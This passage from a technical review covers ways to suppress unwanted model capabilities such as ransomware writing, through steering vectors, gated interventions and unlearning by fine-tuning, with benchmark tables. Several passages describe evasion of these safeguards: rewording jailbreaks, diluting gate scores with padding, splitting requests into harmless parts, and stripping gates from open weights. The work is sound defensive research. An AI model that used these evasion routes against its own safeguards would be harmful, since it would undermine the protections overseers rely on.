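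$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{d \in T}\frac{y'_d - y_d}{1 - y_d}, \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d \in O}(y'_d - y_d)^2},$$

where $T$ holds the datasets for the target and $O$ all the others. Entanglement counts improvements as well as damage. The table gives effectiveness divided by entanglement for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. A negative ratio means that steering moved the target the wrong way.

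| Target and model | ACE | DIM | CAA | PCA | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals, Gemma | 5.96 | – | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.73 |
| Removing refusals, Llama | 7.91 | 6.70 | 0.90 | 0.54 | −0.29 |
| Removing refusals, Qwen | 9.68 | 4.62 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Reducing hallucination, Gemma | −0.96 | −0.66 | 0.04 | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| Reducing hallucination, Llama | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.76 | 0.20 |
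| Reducing hallucination, Qwen | 1.20 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Reducing bias, Gemma | 2.00 | 5.22 | −0.41 | 1.77 | 7.05 |
| Reducing bias, Llama | 4.19 | 5.61 | 4.26 | 2.13 | 1.42 |
| Reducing bias, Qwen | 2.15 | 6.88 | −0.05 | 5.31 | 8.37 |

DIM and ACE ablate a difference-of-means direction, and the other three methods add a vector. On Qwen, LAT scored higher for bias (8.37) than DIM did for refusals (4.62) only because LAT's entanglement was below 0.024. Steering against bias never reached 20 per cent effectiveness, while DIM exceeded 50 per cent for refusals.

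The ratio also measures effectiveness and side effects on different scales. If steering raises a model's bias score from 90 to 92 per cent, it closes a fifth of the gap to a perfect score, which counts as an effectiveness of 0.2. A side effect of the same 2 points counts as 0.02, so the ratio is 10 even though the two changes are the same size. This inflates the ratio most for bias, where scores were already high before steering.

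Some side effects differed between models even when the target was the same. Steering against hallucination pushed Gemma's political answers up to 28 percentage points to the left and Llama's up to 25 points to the right. Social behaviours such as flattery changed the most, while reasoning scores moved by less than 2 per cent on average.

By default, Siu and colleagues discard any setting that changes the model's predictions on ordinary prompts by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. Dropping this filter made steering against refusals and hallucination more effective but often more than doubled entanglement. Steering only when a prompt resembled the target examples gave a better trade-off. For refusals, this was as effective as unfiltered steering, and entanglement stayed close to the filtered level. It worked poorly for bias, where the detector couldn't distinguish relevant prompts from ordinary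 ones.

### Removing the safety cost from a vector

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, applied projection to a real side effect. They steered three chat models towards accepting human correction, seeking power or claiming self-awareness, and the models also became easier to jailbreak. The obvious direction to project out is the one that earlier researchers had found to control refusal, but this helped only modestly. Li and Kasneci therefore trained a new direction $r$ for each vector, removed it, and restored the vector to its original length:

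$$v' = v - (r \cdot v)\,r, \qquad v^* = \frac{\|v\|}{\|v'\|}\,v'.$$

The training favours refusal of harmful requests, but the model must not refuse more harmless requests than before, and its output on prompts about the target behaviour must stay within a tolerance of its output with the original vector. This table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded across all three behaviours and seven types of attack.

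| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Trained direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept 105, 88 and 113 per cent of the intended effect. The figures above 100 may be partly due to restoring the vectors' length, which strengthens whatever remains. Most of the loss of safety therefore resembles an accidental overlap, like a ransomware vector that points towards encryption only because of the examples. On the Qwen models, attacks succeeded less often than with no steering, so the corrected vectors must increase refusal.

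Beyond a certain point, further reductions in attack success weaken the intended behavioural effect. The original power-seeking vector raised attack success on Qwen2.5-14B by 9.9 points and the behaviour score by 1.64 out of 10. With the tightest tolerance, attack success fell 2.7 points below the unsteered level, and the behaviour score still rose by 1.52. Loosening the tolerance tenfold lowered attack success by only another 1.3 points and cut the increase in the behaviour score to 0.65.

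The training constraints also matter. Without either of them, one corrected vector raised Llama's refusal rate on the harmless requests by 50 percentage points and reversed the intended effect.

Li and Kasneci also measured general ability. The table gives the change from the unsteered model in percentage points, averaged over the three behaviours, first for the original vector and then for the corrected one.

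| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | −1.6 / −1.8 | −0.2 / +0.8 | −0.5 / −0.2 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | −6.1 / −6.7 | −0.5 / −0.2 | −0.7 / −0.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −0.5 / −0.4 | −1.3 / −1.9 | −1.7 / −2.6 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | +0.3 / −0.5 | −0.4 / −0.9 | +1.1 / +1.0 |

The correction did little further harm but didn't repair existing harm. Llama still lost over 6 points in mathematics, because the training didn't reward preserving mathematical ability. An engineer could add a constraint for mathematics, though that might leave less room to restore safety. The corrections are also specific to each vector. Removing the average of the trained directions for the three behaviours from a sycophancy vector undid only about half of the loss of safety that vector caused.

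### Turning a vector into edits of components

A vector in the residual stream reaches everything that later layers compute. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, instead use steering vectors to decide which attention heads and neurons to edit. They compute a separate difference of means for the output of each attention block and each feed-forward block. They then score each component by how closely its average output lines up with the vector for its block:

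$$g_i = \cos(v_i,\, W_i\mu_i),$$

where $W_i$ is the component's output weights and $\mu_i$ is the average activation entering them. A positive score means that the component usually pushes towards the behaviour, and a negative one that it pushes against it. The size of the edit is

$$\lambda_i = \text{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \tau,\ 0)}{s}.$$

The threshold $\tau$ limits how many components change, and $s$ controls how much they do. With $\tau = 0.2$ and $s = 1$, components with scores of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1 receive edits of 0.3, −0.1 and 0. The last step changes the weights:

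$$W_i \rightarrow W_i + \lambda_i\,\hat v_i\,\hat k_i^{\top}, \qquad \hat k_i = \frac{W_i^{\top} v_i}{\|W_i^{\top} v_i\|}.$$

The edit multiplies the part of the component's output that lies along the vector by $1 + \lambda_i / \|W_i^{\top}\hat v_i\|$ and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if $\|W_i^{\top}\hat v_i\|$ is 1.5, an edit with $\lambda_i = 0.3$ increases the component's output in the direction of the behaviour by 20 per cent. To suppress ransomware, the engineer would use vectors that point from ransomware answers towards refusals.

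Sun and colleagues report that, at equal performance on ordinary tasks, the method beat the best steering baseline by 17.2 per cent on safety, 9.8 per cent on truthfulness and 12.2 per cent on shortening the model's reasoning. The edited model also needs no intervention at run time.

The score $g_i$, however, doesn't account for the wanted function. A head that lines up well with the vector receives a large edit even if the model's work on backup software depends on the same part of the head's output. An engineer could exempt components that rank highly on the retain set, as the set-difference rule does, or project the capability out of the vector before scoring.

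### Method, strength or target

Reversing the vector can help show why steering causes damage. If adding the vector weakens a capability because the two overlap, subtracting it should strengthen that capability, at least at low strengths. If any large push would disturb the model, adding and subtracting should both do harm. Yang and colleagues found signs of overlap on Gemma-2-2B, where some weak interventions raised MMLU accuracy and the reversed vectors did not. In Li and Kasneci's tests, the Qwen models generally became easier to jailbreak when steered in one direction and harder when steered in the other, but Llama became easier to jailbreak in both. Overlap calls for projection or a different vector, while general disturbance calls for a lower steering strength.

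Differences in steering strength probably explain much of why studies report different side effects. Siu and colleagues filtered out disruptive settings and saw little change in reasoning, while Auto Steer's default setting lowered one model's MMLU score by about 20 points. The studies also used different methods and tests, so strength may not explain the whole difference.

The side effects of steering depend on the method as well as the strength. Steering with A-PSR expressed concepts three times as strongly as steering with the difference of means, and lost about half as much relevance. Li and Kasneci's corrected vectors had the same length and strength as the originals but avoided most of the loss of safety.

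Some damage comes from changing the target itself, so a better steering method can't remove it. In SteerScope, a fixed prompt made answers less relevant even though it didn't edit any activations. Likewise, a vector that suppresses a single skill used to write both ransomware and backup software will impair the model's ability to write either.

Yang and colleagues varied method, strength and target on both of their models, but they averaged the results over many concepts, so the results don't show what causes the damage for any one target. An engineer can get a rough answer for a particular target by comparing steering with prompting. The engineer runs the steering method at several strengths, picks the weakest one that has enough effect, and looks for a prompt with the same effect. If the prompt does much less damage, the steering method is at fault. If both damage the same capability, the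 target is probably at fault. The prompt is only a control and would be a poor safeguard, because a user who wants ransomware can argue against it in their own prompt.

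## Intervening only on the inputs that call for it

When an engineer prunes a mixed neuron or steers every prompt, the side effects reach every request, including those unrelated to ransomware. The engineer can instead leave the component in place and suppress it only on some inputs. A *gate* is a rule that determines whether to intervene, based on an input or the activations it produces. It can help even when ransomware and backup software depend on the same skill, as long as the purpose is clear from the request.

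### The cost of a gate's mistakes

Suppose that suppressing a component always lowers coding ability by 10 points. If the gate wrongly triggers the suppression on 2 per cent of ordinary inputs, the average loss on those inputs as a whole is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points. If the gate also misses 15 per cent of ransomware requests, those requests reach the unmodified model.

With a gate, the engineer can afford much harsher interventions. In the earlier example with six settings, setting E cut the unwanted score from 80 to 10 but lost 30 points of capability. Behind this gate, E would lose an average of only 0.6 points, and the average unwanted score would be

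$$0.15 \times 80 + 0.85 \times 10 = 20.5.$$

That meets both requirements, an unwanted score of at most 25 and a loss of at most 5 points, which none of the six settings could do alone.

The gate is less safe than these averages suggest, because an attacker can reword a request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 15 per cent chance of getting past the gate, at least one of five attempts would succeed 56 per cent of the time. False alarms can also far outnumber correct alarms. If one request in 10,000 is for ransomware, the gate fires wrongly about 200 times for each ransomware request.

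### Gates built from SAE features

Farrell and colleagues' clamp is already crudely gated, since it acts only on tokens where a selected feature is active. But a single stray token can trigger it. If each token of an ordinary text had a 1 per cent chance of triggering the clamp, 87 per cent of 200-token texts would have at least one token clamped.

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) tests two stricter versions on Gemma-2-2B. Clamp Prime raises the activation threshold for clamping from zero to a small positive value. Refusal Clamp uses the selected features only to detect when to intervene. If any of them exceeds the threshold, it sets a different feature, which an automatic labelling tool associates with refusal, to −500. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 25.

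| Method | Hazardous biology | Selected MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58.6 | 57.1 |
| RMU (retraining) | 31.5 | 58.3 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 |

Refusal Clamp ranks first on Khoriaty and colleagues' combined score, but an engineer who can accept a loss of at most 2 points would have to reject it. The comparison with RMU is also not quite even, because the researchers chose their features using harmless biology as the retain set, while RMU had only Wikipedia text. They acknowledge that this probably favours their method on subjects close to biology. Despite its name, Refusal Clamp may not work by making the model refuse. Its negative value should push the model away from refusal, and in a small adversarial test the model produced gibberish.

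Dynamic SAE Guardrails, the full method of Muhamed and colleagues, looks at the whole input before deciding. It computes the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{tokens with an active selected feature}}{\text{all tokens}}.$$

The engineer computes $\rho$ for every text in the retain set and usually takes the 95th percentile as the threshold, so about one retain text in twenty would trigger the gate. The method sets every selected feature to $-c$ on every token if a text's $\rho$ is above the threshold, and otherwise changes nothing. With a threshold of 0.1, a 40-token request with 12 active tokens ($\rho = 0.3$) triggers the gate. A 400-token article with 8 active tokens ($\rho = 0.02$) doesn't, although Farrell and colleagues' clamp would have altered all eight.

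The next table adds the full method and a second subject to the earlier comparison on Gemma-2-2B. As before, MMLU accuracy may fall by no more than about 1 per cent. Each cell gives accuracy on the hazardous questions, then on MMLU.

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues' clamp | 59.2 / 99.0 | 52.7 / 99.2 |
| RMU (retraining) | 50.0 / 99.5 | 88.0 / 99.2 |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6 / 99.3 | 26.7 / 99.7 |

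Better feature selection explains some of the improvement, but a separate test isolated the gate's effect. With the same selection method and no gate, clamps stronger than 100 removed the hazardous knowledge but also lowered MMLU accuracy. Adding the gate kept MMLU accuracy above 99 per cent, which allowed a clamp of 500.

The gate also worked when the two sets were very similar. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned the model on BBC news articles and had it forget some of them. Its score on questions about those articles fell from 29.5 to 0.4, while its score on questions about the other articles fell only from 26.8 to 25.7. The gate was less successful at stopping the model from reproducing the forgotten articles word for word, where the score fell from 21.2 to 11.8.

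Waiting for more evidence can also let unwanted requests through. Muhamed and colleagues prove that adding the gate reduces false alarms without losing coverage if no unwanted input has a $\rho$ above zero but at or below the threshold. Real unwanted requests may well fall in that range. Because $\rho$ is a proportion, an attacker could in principle also lower it by adding unrelated text. A 100-token request with 30 active tokens has a $\rho$ of 0.3, but adding 900 tokens of recipes could bring it down to 0.03.

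### Gating neurons and whole skills

In their work on skill unlearning, where selective pruning failed to remove programming, Li and colleagues developed two methods that keep the shared neurons.

*Neuron Adjust* has a separate gate for each neuron. It looks at the neuron's value $v$ before the activation function, and models that value as a normal distribution with mean $\mu_f$ and standard deviation $\sigma_f$ on the skill to forget, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ on the skill to keep. If the current value fits the keep distribution at least as well, the method leaves it alone. Otherwise, it replaces $v$ with

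$$v' = \mu_r - \sigma_r\,\frac{v - \mu_f}{\sigma_f}$$

with probability $p_f/(p_f + p_r)$, where $p_f$ and $p_r$ are the likelihoods of $v$ under the two distributions. For example, suppose a neuron averages 3 on programming and 0 on mathematics, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. A value of 4 almost certainly comes from programming, so the method almost always changes it to −1. The neuron remains available for mathematics.

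The method checks each neuron separately, which is a weakness because an unrelated input can easily give some neurons values typical of the forgotten skill. When Li and colleagues made Llama-3-8B forget German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic, its performance in one or more of the other languages also fell significantly.

*Key Space Detection* records the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's activation in a layer on the forget set. If a query puts every neuron in the layer within $\alpha$ standard deviations of its mean, the model stops and returns the message "Your query is not valid." In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, nearly all the school mathematics questions fell inside this region at $\alpha = 15$. The region contained no programming questions for $\alpha$ between 15 and 20, and a few above 20.

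On models of up to 70 billion parameters, this method reduced performance on the forgotten skill by over 80 per cent for most tasks, and performance on other skills and MMLU by less than 10 per cent. But word problems and Python exercises are easy to tell apart, and the researchers reported the best of three runs. They also note that the inputs for one skill may not form a box, so the region could include other, untested abilities.

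*GAPS* (2026) also gates individual neurons, steering each one at each step only if the unwanted concept explains its current activation better than the wanted concept does. The method reduced toxicity in a Gemma 3 model from 6.52 to 0.48 per cent at a matched loss of capability, and most of the gain came from this per-neuron check rather than from the choice of neurons. The check gives the two concepts equal prior probability. If most requests are harmless, the engineer can lower the prior for the unwanted concept so that the method steers neurons less often.

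### Steering that nearly vanishes on ordinary inputs

A gate doesn't need a threshold. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace a fixed refusal vector $r$ with one that depends on the activation $h$:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\Delta h.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the steering strength and $\Delta$ is a matrix. The aim is for $\Delta h$ to be close to zero on ordinary prompts and close to $r$ on malicious ones. The engineer builds $\Delta$ in three steps:

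1. Collect the activations of many ordinary prompts as the columns of a matrix $H_b$, and find the directions that those activations hardly use. These form the *null space* of $H_b$, the set of vectors $x$ for which $x^{\top}H_b = 0$. Real activations use every direction a little, so Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest eigenvalues of $H_bH_b^{\top}$ as zero.
2. Compute the matrix $P$ that keeps only the part of an activation lying in those directions, so that $PH_b \approx 0$.
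3. Fit a second matrix $M$ by regularised least squares so that $MPh \approx r$ on malicious prompts, and set $\Delta = MP$.

Suppose activations have two coordinates and ordinary prompts use only the first, so $P$ keeps only the second. A malicious prompt at (3, 2) becomes (0, 2), which $M$ turns into $r$. An ordinary prompt at (5, 0) becomes (0, 0) and is not pushed, whatever the strength. A harmless question about malware, at (4, 0.5), becomes (0, 0.5) and receives a quarter of $r$. The constraint therefore protects prompts only to the extent that they resemble the ordinary ones in $H_b$.

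Sheng and colleagues tested the method against seven types of jailbreak. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of attacks the model resisted, followed by its average score on four tests of usefulness.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.0 / 67.1 | 20.6 / 77.6 | 24.7 / 63.8 |
| Refusal vector on every input | 100 / 29.1 | 100 / 19.7 | 99.4 / 2.4 |
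| CAST (a threshold gate) | 80.6 / 30.2 | 67.3 / 30.1 | 73.0 / 25.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9 / 67.3 | 97.3 / 75.9 | 98.2 / 62.4 |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all of the models' usefulness. The models' compliance rate on safe questions that look dangerous fell by 1.2 to 2.8 points. CAST scored zero on both mathematics tests with all three models, apparently because its gate misclassified the problems as malicious prompts.

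That failure doesn't show that threshold gates are generally worse. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two methods on toxicity, allowing at most a 5 per cent rise in perplexity and a 3 per cent fall in MMLU accuracy. On Qwen2.5-7B, CAST reduced toxicity from 29.4 to 11.1 per cent with no loss on MMLU, while AlphaSteer reduced it to 16.3 per cent. AlphaSteer learns a large matrix, which the researchers say makes it prone to overfitting when examples are scarce.

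Their own method uses a soft gate. A small classifier at each layer gives every token a value $g$ between 0 and 1 according to how much it resembles toxic text, and the activation $x$ becomes

$$(1 - g)\,x + g\,T(x),$$

where $T(x)$ is the steered activation. With only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences to train the classifiers, adding this gate to an ordinary steering vector lowered toxicity on the same Qwen model from 14.2 to 9.8 per cent within the same limits. It also helped on two smaller models.

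### Damage near the boundary

False alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly over ordinary requests. Suppose that the 2 per cent in the first example all fall on encryption questions, which make up 4 per cent of ordinary requests. The gate then fires on half of those questions, and the average loss on them is 5 points, compared with 0.2 across all ordinary requests. This would barely affect the score on a general benchmark, so the engineer should measure the false-alarm rate separately on backup scripts, malware analysis and other topics close to the target.

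The false-alarm rate also has to be measured on realistic inputs. Muhamed and colleagues set their threshold so that 5 per cent of Wikipedia texts trigger the gate. On the MMLU questions in their biology test, the model got only about 2 of 305 wrong, which suggests a much lower rate. Another kind of input could just as easily have a higher one. A gate that never fires on 300 harmless prompts could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 1 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

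A gate can also learn the wrong cue. In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on SAE features and had the model answer "I don't know" whenever the classifier fired. Accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell to zero in two small models, while their MMLU scores fell by 0.5 and 1.4 points. The original models scored only about 33 per cent on the hazardous questions, not far above guessing, and a model that always answers "I don't know" scores below guessing regardless of its knowledge. The researchers traced some of the false alarms and found that several came from features for answering style. One feature responded to openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the forget set but have nothing to do with cybersecurity. Such a gate might also miss a hazardous answer written in a different style.

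Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, measured how much rewording affects a gate. Their gate compares each prompt with clusters of forget-set material, using a separate small model that represents the meaning of sentences. It fired on 86 per cent of questions about the invented authors that a model had to forget, but on only 74 per cent when the researchers wrapped those questions in jailbreak templates. It fired on 1 per cent of unrelated inputs, which is encouraging but doesn't measure errors on inputs near the boundary.

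The intervention needs to be tested separately from the gate, because a gate that fires correctly achieves little if the intervention it triggers is weak. Turani and colleagues kept their gate but replaced the steering with an instruction to refuse. On the smaller of two forget sets, the overlap between the model's answers and those it was meant to forget was 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.50 with steering.

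Some targets, such as bias in SteeringSafety, may have no threshold that works well enough. A gate that checks each request separately also can't stop someone who asks for ransomware as a series of harmless-looking parts.

### When the weights are public

A run-time gate leaves the weights unchanged, so the model still has the unwanted skill. A company that runs the model on its own servers can nevertheless rely on a gate. Gates can also be quick to set up; Turani and colleagues prepared theirs in 1.3 to 10.6 minutes on one GPU.

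Anyone who can download the weights can run the model without the gate. Khoriaty and colleagues call removing the intervention trivial in that setting, and Turani and colleagues recommend their method only for models whose weights stay private. An engineer who plans to release a model's weights therefore has to change the weights rather than rely on a gate.

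## Fine-tuning the shared components instead of removing them

When a gate isn't enough, the engineer can retrain a mixed component instead of deleting it, adjusting its weights until it responds differently to wanted and unwanted requests.

### One neuron with two weights

Suppose a model uses a single neuron to write all its encryption code. The neuron has two inputs, $e$ for file encryption and $m$ for a malicious purpose, and its activation is $w_e e + w_m m$, or zero if that is negative. A backup request has $e = 1$ and $m = 0$, while a ransomware request has $e = 1$ and $m = 1$. The weights $(w_e, w_m)$ start at (1, 0), so the neuron's activation is 1 for both requests.

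Let the forget loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_e + w_m)^2$, which is zero when the neuron outputs zero on ransomware requests. Let the retain loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_e - 1)^2$, which penalises any change in the neuron's output on backup requests.

| Intervention | Weights | Activation on backup | Activation on ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Deletion | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Training on the forget loss alone | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
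| Training on both losses | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

Training with the forget loss alone lowers both weights equally, because both contribute to the activation on ransomware. This halves the activation on backup requests. With the retain loss added, training finds weights that serve both goals.

Like a gate, fine-tuning works only if the purpose of a request can be inferred from the request itself. Otherwise $m$ is zero in both cases, and no choice of weights can separate them.

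### The two-part loss and RMU

Most retraining methods put a weight on the retain term of their loss,

$$L = L_{forget} + \alpha L_{retain},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ protects more capability and usually slows the forgetting. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) is the best-known example. It comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, the paper that also introduced the WMDP questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Its loss is

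$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\,\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\,\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2,$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at one chosen layer, $\theta_0$ is the original set of weights, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets how far to push. The first term replaces the activations on hazardous text with something later layers can't use. The second keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were.

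The first version of the method, called CUT, used a direction from expert to novice instead of a random one. Li and colleagues computed it by subtracting the activations on prompts like "You are an expert at bioterrorism" from those on the same prompts with "a novice" in place of "an expert". They then updated only three layers to push the activations on hazardous text in that direction. The table gives the results for this version in per cent, where guessing scores 25.

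| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B with CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Zephyr-7B with selective synaptic dampening | 55.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B with CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

Selective synaptic dampening lost 17 points on MMLU and removed much less, though a better threshold might have narrowed the gap.

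Damage close to the target does not show in the MMLU averages. Zephyr kept its scores in college biology and college computer science but lost much of its introductory knowledge of virology and computer security. The retain set was Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues had collected material closer to the target, but they found that CUT worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set, because training on similar text restored the knowledge they were trying to remove.

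RMU is still competitive with other retraining methods. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared it with eight of them on three recent models. Among the methods that left the models usable, RMU removed the most knowledge in three of the six combinations of model and subject.

| Model | Hazardous biology | MMLU after removing biology | Hazardous cybersecurity |
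|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 → 44.1 | 82.4 → 82.4 | 57.6 → 27.5 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 → 37.4 | 85.0 → 84.3 | 58.9 → 35.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 → 29.2 | 74.3 → 70.0 | 50.8 → 26.8 |

The comparison also shows why the retain term matters. Gradient ascent, which only raises the loss on the forget set, left every model with a score of zero on school mathematics. RMU's main weakness is that much of the hazardous knowledge returns when someone fine-tunes the model on ordinary data.

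### Choosing where to update

RMU's restriction to a few layers is a rough way to limit side effects. SIMU (selective influence machine unlearning) restricts updates to particular neurons. Its developers, Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), in *SIMU*, score each feed-forward neuron on the forget set with

$$\text{Att} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \beta_i \left.\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial a}\right|_{a = \frac{j}{m}\beta_i},$$

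where $\beta_i$ is the neuron's normal activation on example $i$ and $L_i$ is the loss on that example. They raise the activation from near zero to its normal value in $m$ steps and average the gradients on the way. A single gradient can be flat at the normal value even when the neuron matters, and the average avoids this. (A neuron that supports the right answer lowers the loss, so it gets a negative score. The method then selects high scores, so the published formula probably has a sign error.)

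A neuron is *critical* if its score exceeds a chosen fraction of the highest score in its layer. Training then changes only the critical neurons and the attention layers, using a loss that penalises success on the forget set and failure on the retain set.

This mask can include neurons that the wanted function needs, which the set-difference rule would exclude. Fine-tuning can therefore change a mixed neuron that is critical to the forget set, and only the retain term protects its wanted function.

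The table compares SIMU with the same training without the mask, on TOFU's invented authors. It gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Model and method | Authors to forget | Authors to keep | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 85.3 | 85.8 | 86.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, no mask | 10.3 | 72.3 | 82.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, SIMU | 20.0 | 78.0 | 82.9 |
| OLMo-1B, original | 77.5 | 78.8 | 48.7 |
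| OLMo-1B, no mask | 22.8 | 78.0 | 38.5 |
| OLMo-1B, SIMU | 10.3 | 75.5 | 42.7 |

Training with the mask removed less of the target knowledge from Llama and preserved more of the rest, which weaker training without a mask might also have achieved. In OLMo, it removed more of the target knowledge but preserved slightly less about the other authors. So on this benchmark, the mask may mostly have changed the balance between removing and preserving knowledge, apart from a small gain on world facts.

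A second benchmark, LUME, gives better evidence. It covers creative texts, fake personal details and real documents. On Llama, both methods reduced the score for forgotten knowledge to zero, but the score for retained knowledge was 0.71 with the mask and 0.62 without it. On OLMo, the gain was tiny (0.854 with the mask and 0.850 without it). Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the larger model stores the forget set in fewer neurons, which would make a mask more effective.

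### Choosing what to suppress

Masking neurons runs into the old problem that neurons are mixed. An engineer can instead specify the change in terms of SAE features and let training find the weights that produce it. CRISP, by Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, works in two stages. It first selects features that are active on many more tokens of the target text than of the retain text, and drops any whose total activation isn't also much higher there. It then trains small matrices added to the model's weights to minimise a loss with three parts:

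- the average activation of the selected features on the target text
- the distance between the new and the original activations on the retain text
- the same distance on 20 fluent sentences about the subject, so that the model can still write coherently about it.

Clamping suppresses a feature wherever it activates. CRISP instead changes the weights to suppress the feature on hazardous text while keeping activations on harmless text the same.

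Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings of each method and kept the one that scored best on separate validation questions. Each cell gives accuracy on hazardous questions, related harmless subjects and MMLU.

| Subject and model | Original | RMU | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.3 / 76.8 / 61.2 | 34.5 / 67.8 / 59.5 | 30.9 / 74.1 / 60.3 |
| Biology, Gemma-2-2B | 55.3 / 55.3 / 46.3 | 27.8 / 48.8 / 42.8 | 29.7 / 54.5 / 46.3 |
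| Cybersecurity, Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0 / 54.0 / 61.2 | 33.7 / 55.0 / 61.2 | 29.4 / 53.0 / 58.9 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma-2-2B | 33.9 / 39.0 / 46.3 | 28.7 / 36.0 / 44.8 | 27.3 / 38.0 / 46.3 |

CRISP's advantage is clearest in biology, where Llama lost 9 points on harmless questions with RMU and under 3 with CRISP. On cybersecurity, the differences in the middle figure are one or two questions out of about a hundred. Llama also lost 2.3 points on MMLU there with CRISP and none with RMU, so an engineer who allows a loss of at most 2 points would have to reject that setting of CRISP. Both methods also made the writing less fluent. On biology prompts, Llama's fluency score fell from 1.24 out of 2 to 0.77 with CRISP and 0.56 with RMU.

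Some of the selected features were mixed. An automatic labelling tool described one of Gemma's features as being about flowers and another as being about financial crises, but Ashuach and colleagues found that the first also responds to text on viral replication, and the second to text on poisoning and terrorism. General biology text in the retain set might protect the model's knowledge of flowers, but it is unlikely to protect its knowledge of financial crises, and none of the tests would have detected that loss.

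A different approach is to ablate the unwanted features and retrain what is left. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced one version, SHIFT, for classifiers that rely on the wrong cue. In its example, a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies has learned to use gender. A person reviews the SAE features that the classifier depends on and ablates those irrelevant to predicting profession. According to the paper, this may also disrupt the intended signal, as happens when a feature carries both that signal and the unwanted cue.

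Retraining repairs much of that disruption. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that after SHIFT, accuracy at predicting professions was 88.5 per cent, and 76.0 per cent for the classifier's worst group. Retraining after the ablation raised these to 93.1 and 89.0 per cent. Accuracy at predicting gender fell from 54.0 to 52.0 per cent, close to the 50 expected from guessing, so the classifier did not relearn the gender cue through its remaining features. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reached comparable accuracy with a faster way of finding the features. However, the retraining covered only a linear classifier, and repairing a whole language model is a bigger job.

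Concept ablation fine-tuning (2025) ablates the unwanted concepts during training, so the model can't use them to lower its loss and has to learn the new task by other means. Ashuach and colleagues point out that it is meant to prevent unintended generalisation from the fine-tuning data rather than to remove existing knowledge. That makes it a candidate for addressing problems like emergent misalignment, but less relevant to a model that already knows how to write ransomware.

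### When the two gradients conflict

All these methods add a forget term to a retain term, and the two can pull the same weight in opposite directions. The goals conflict when the gradients of the forget and retain losses, $g_f$ and $g_r$, have a negative dot product ($g_f \cdot g_r < 0$), because moving the weights against one gradient to lower its loss then raises the other loss.

The weights are *Pareto stationary* if there are two non-negative numbers $\mu_f$ and $\mu_r$, adding up to 1, such that

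$$\mu_f\,g_f + \mu_r\,g_r = 0.$$

This happens when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, or when one of them is zero. For smooth losses, every point on the true Pareto front is Pareto stationary, but many other points are too.

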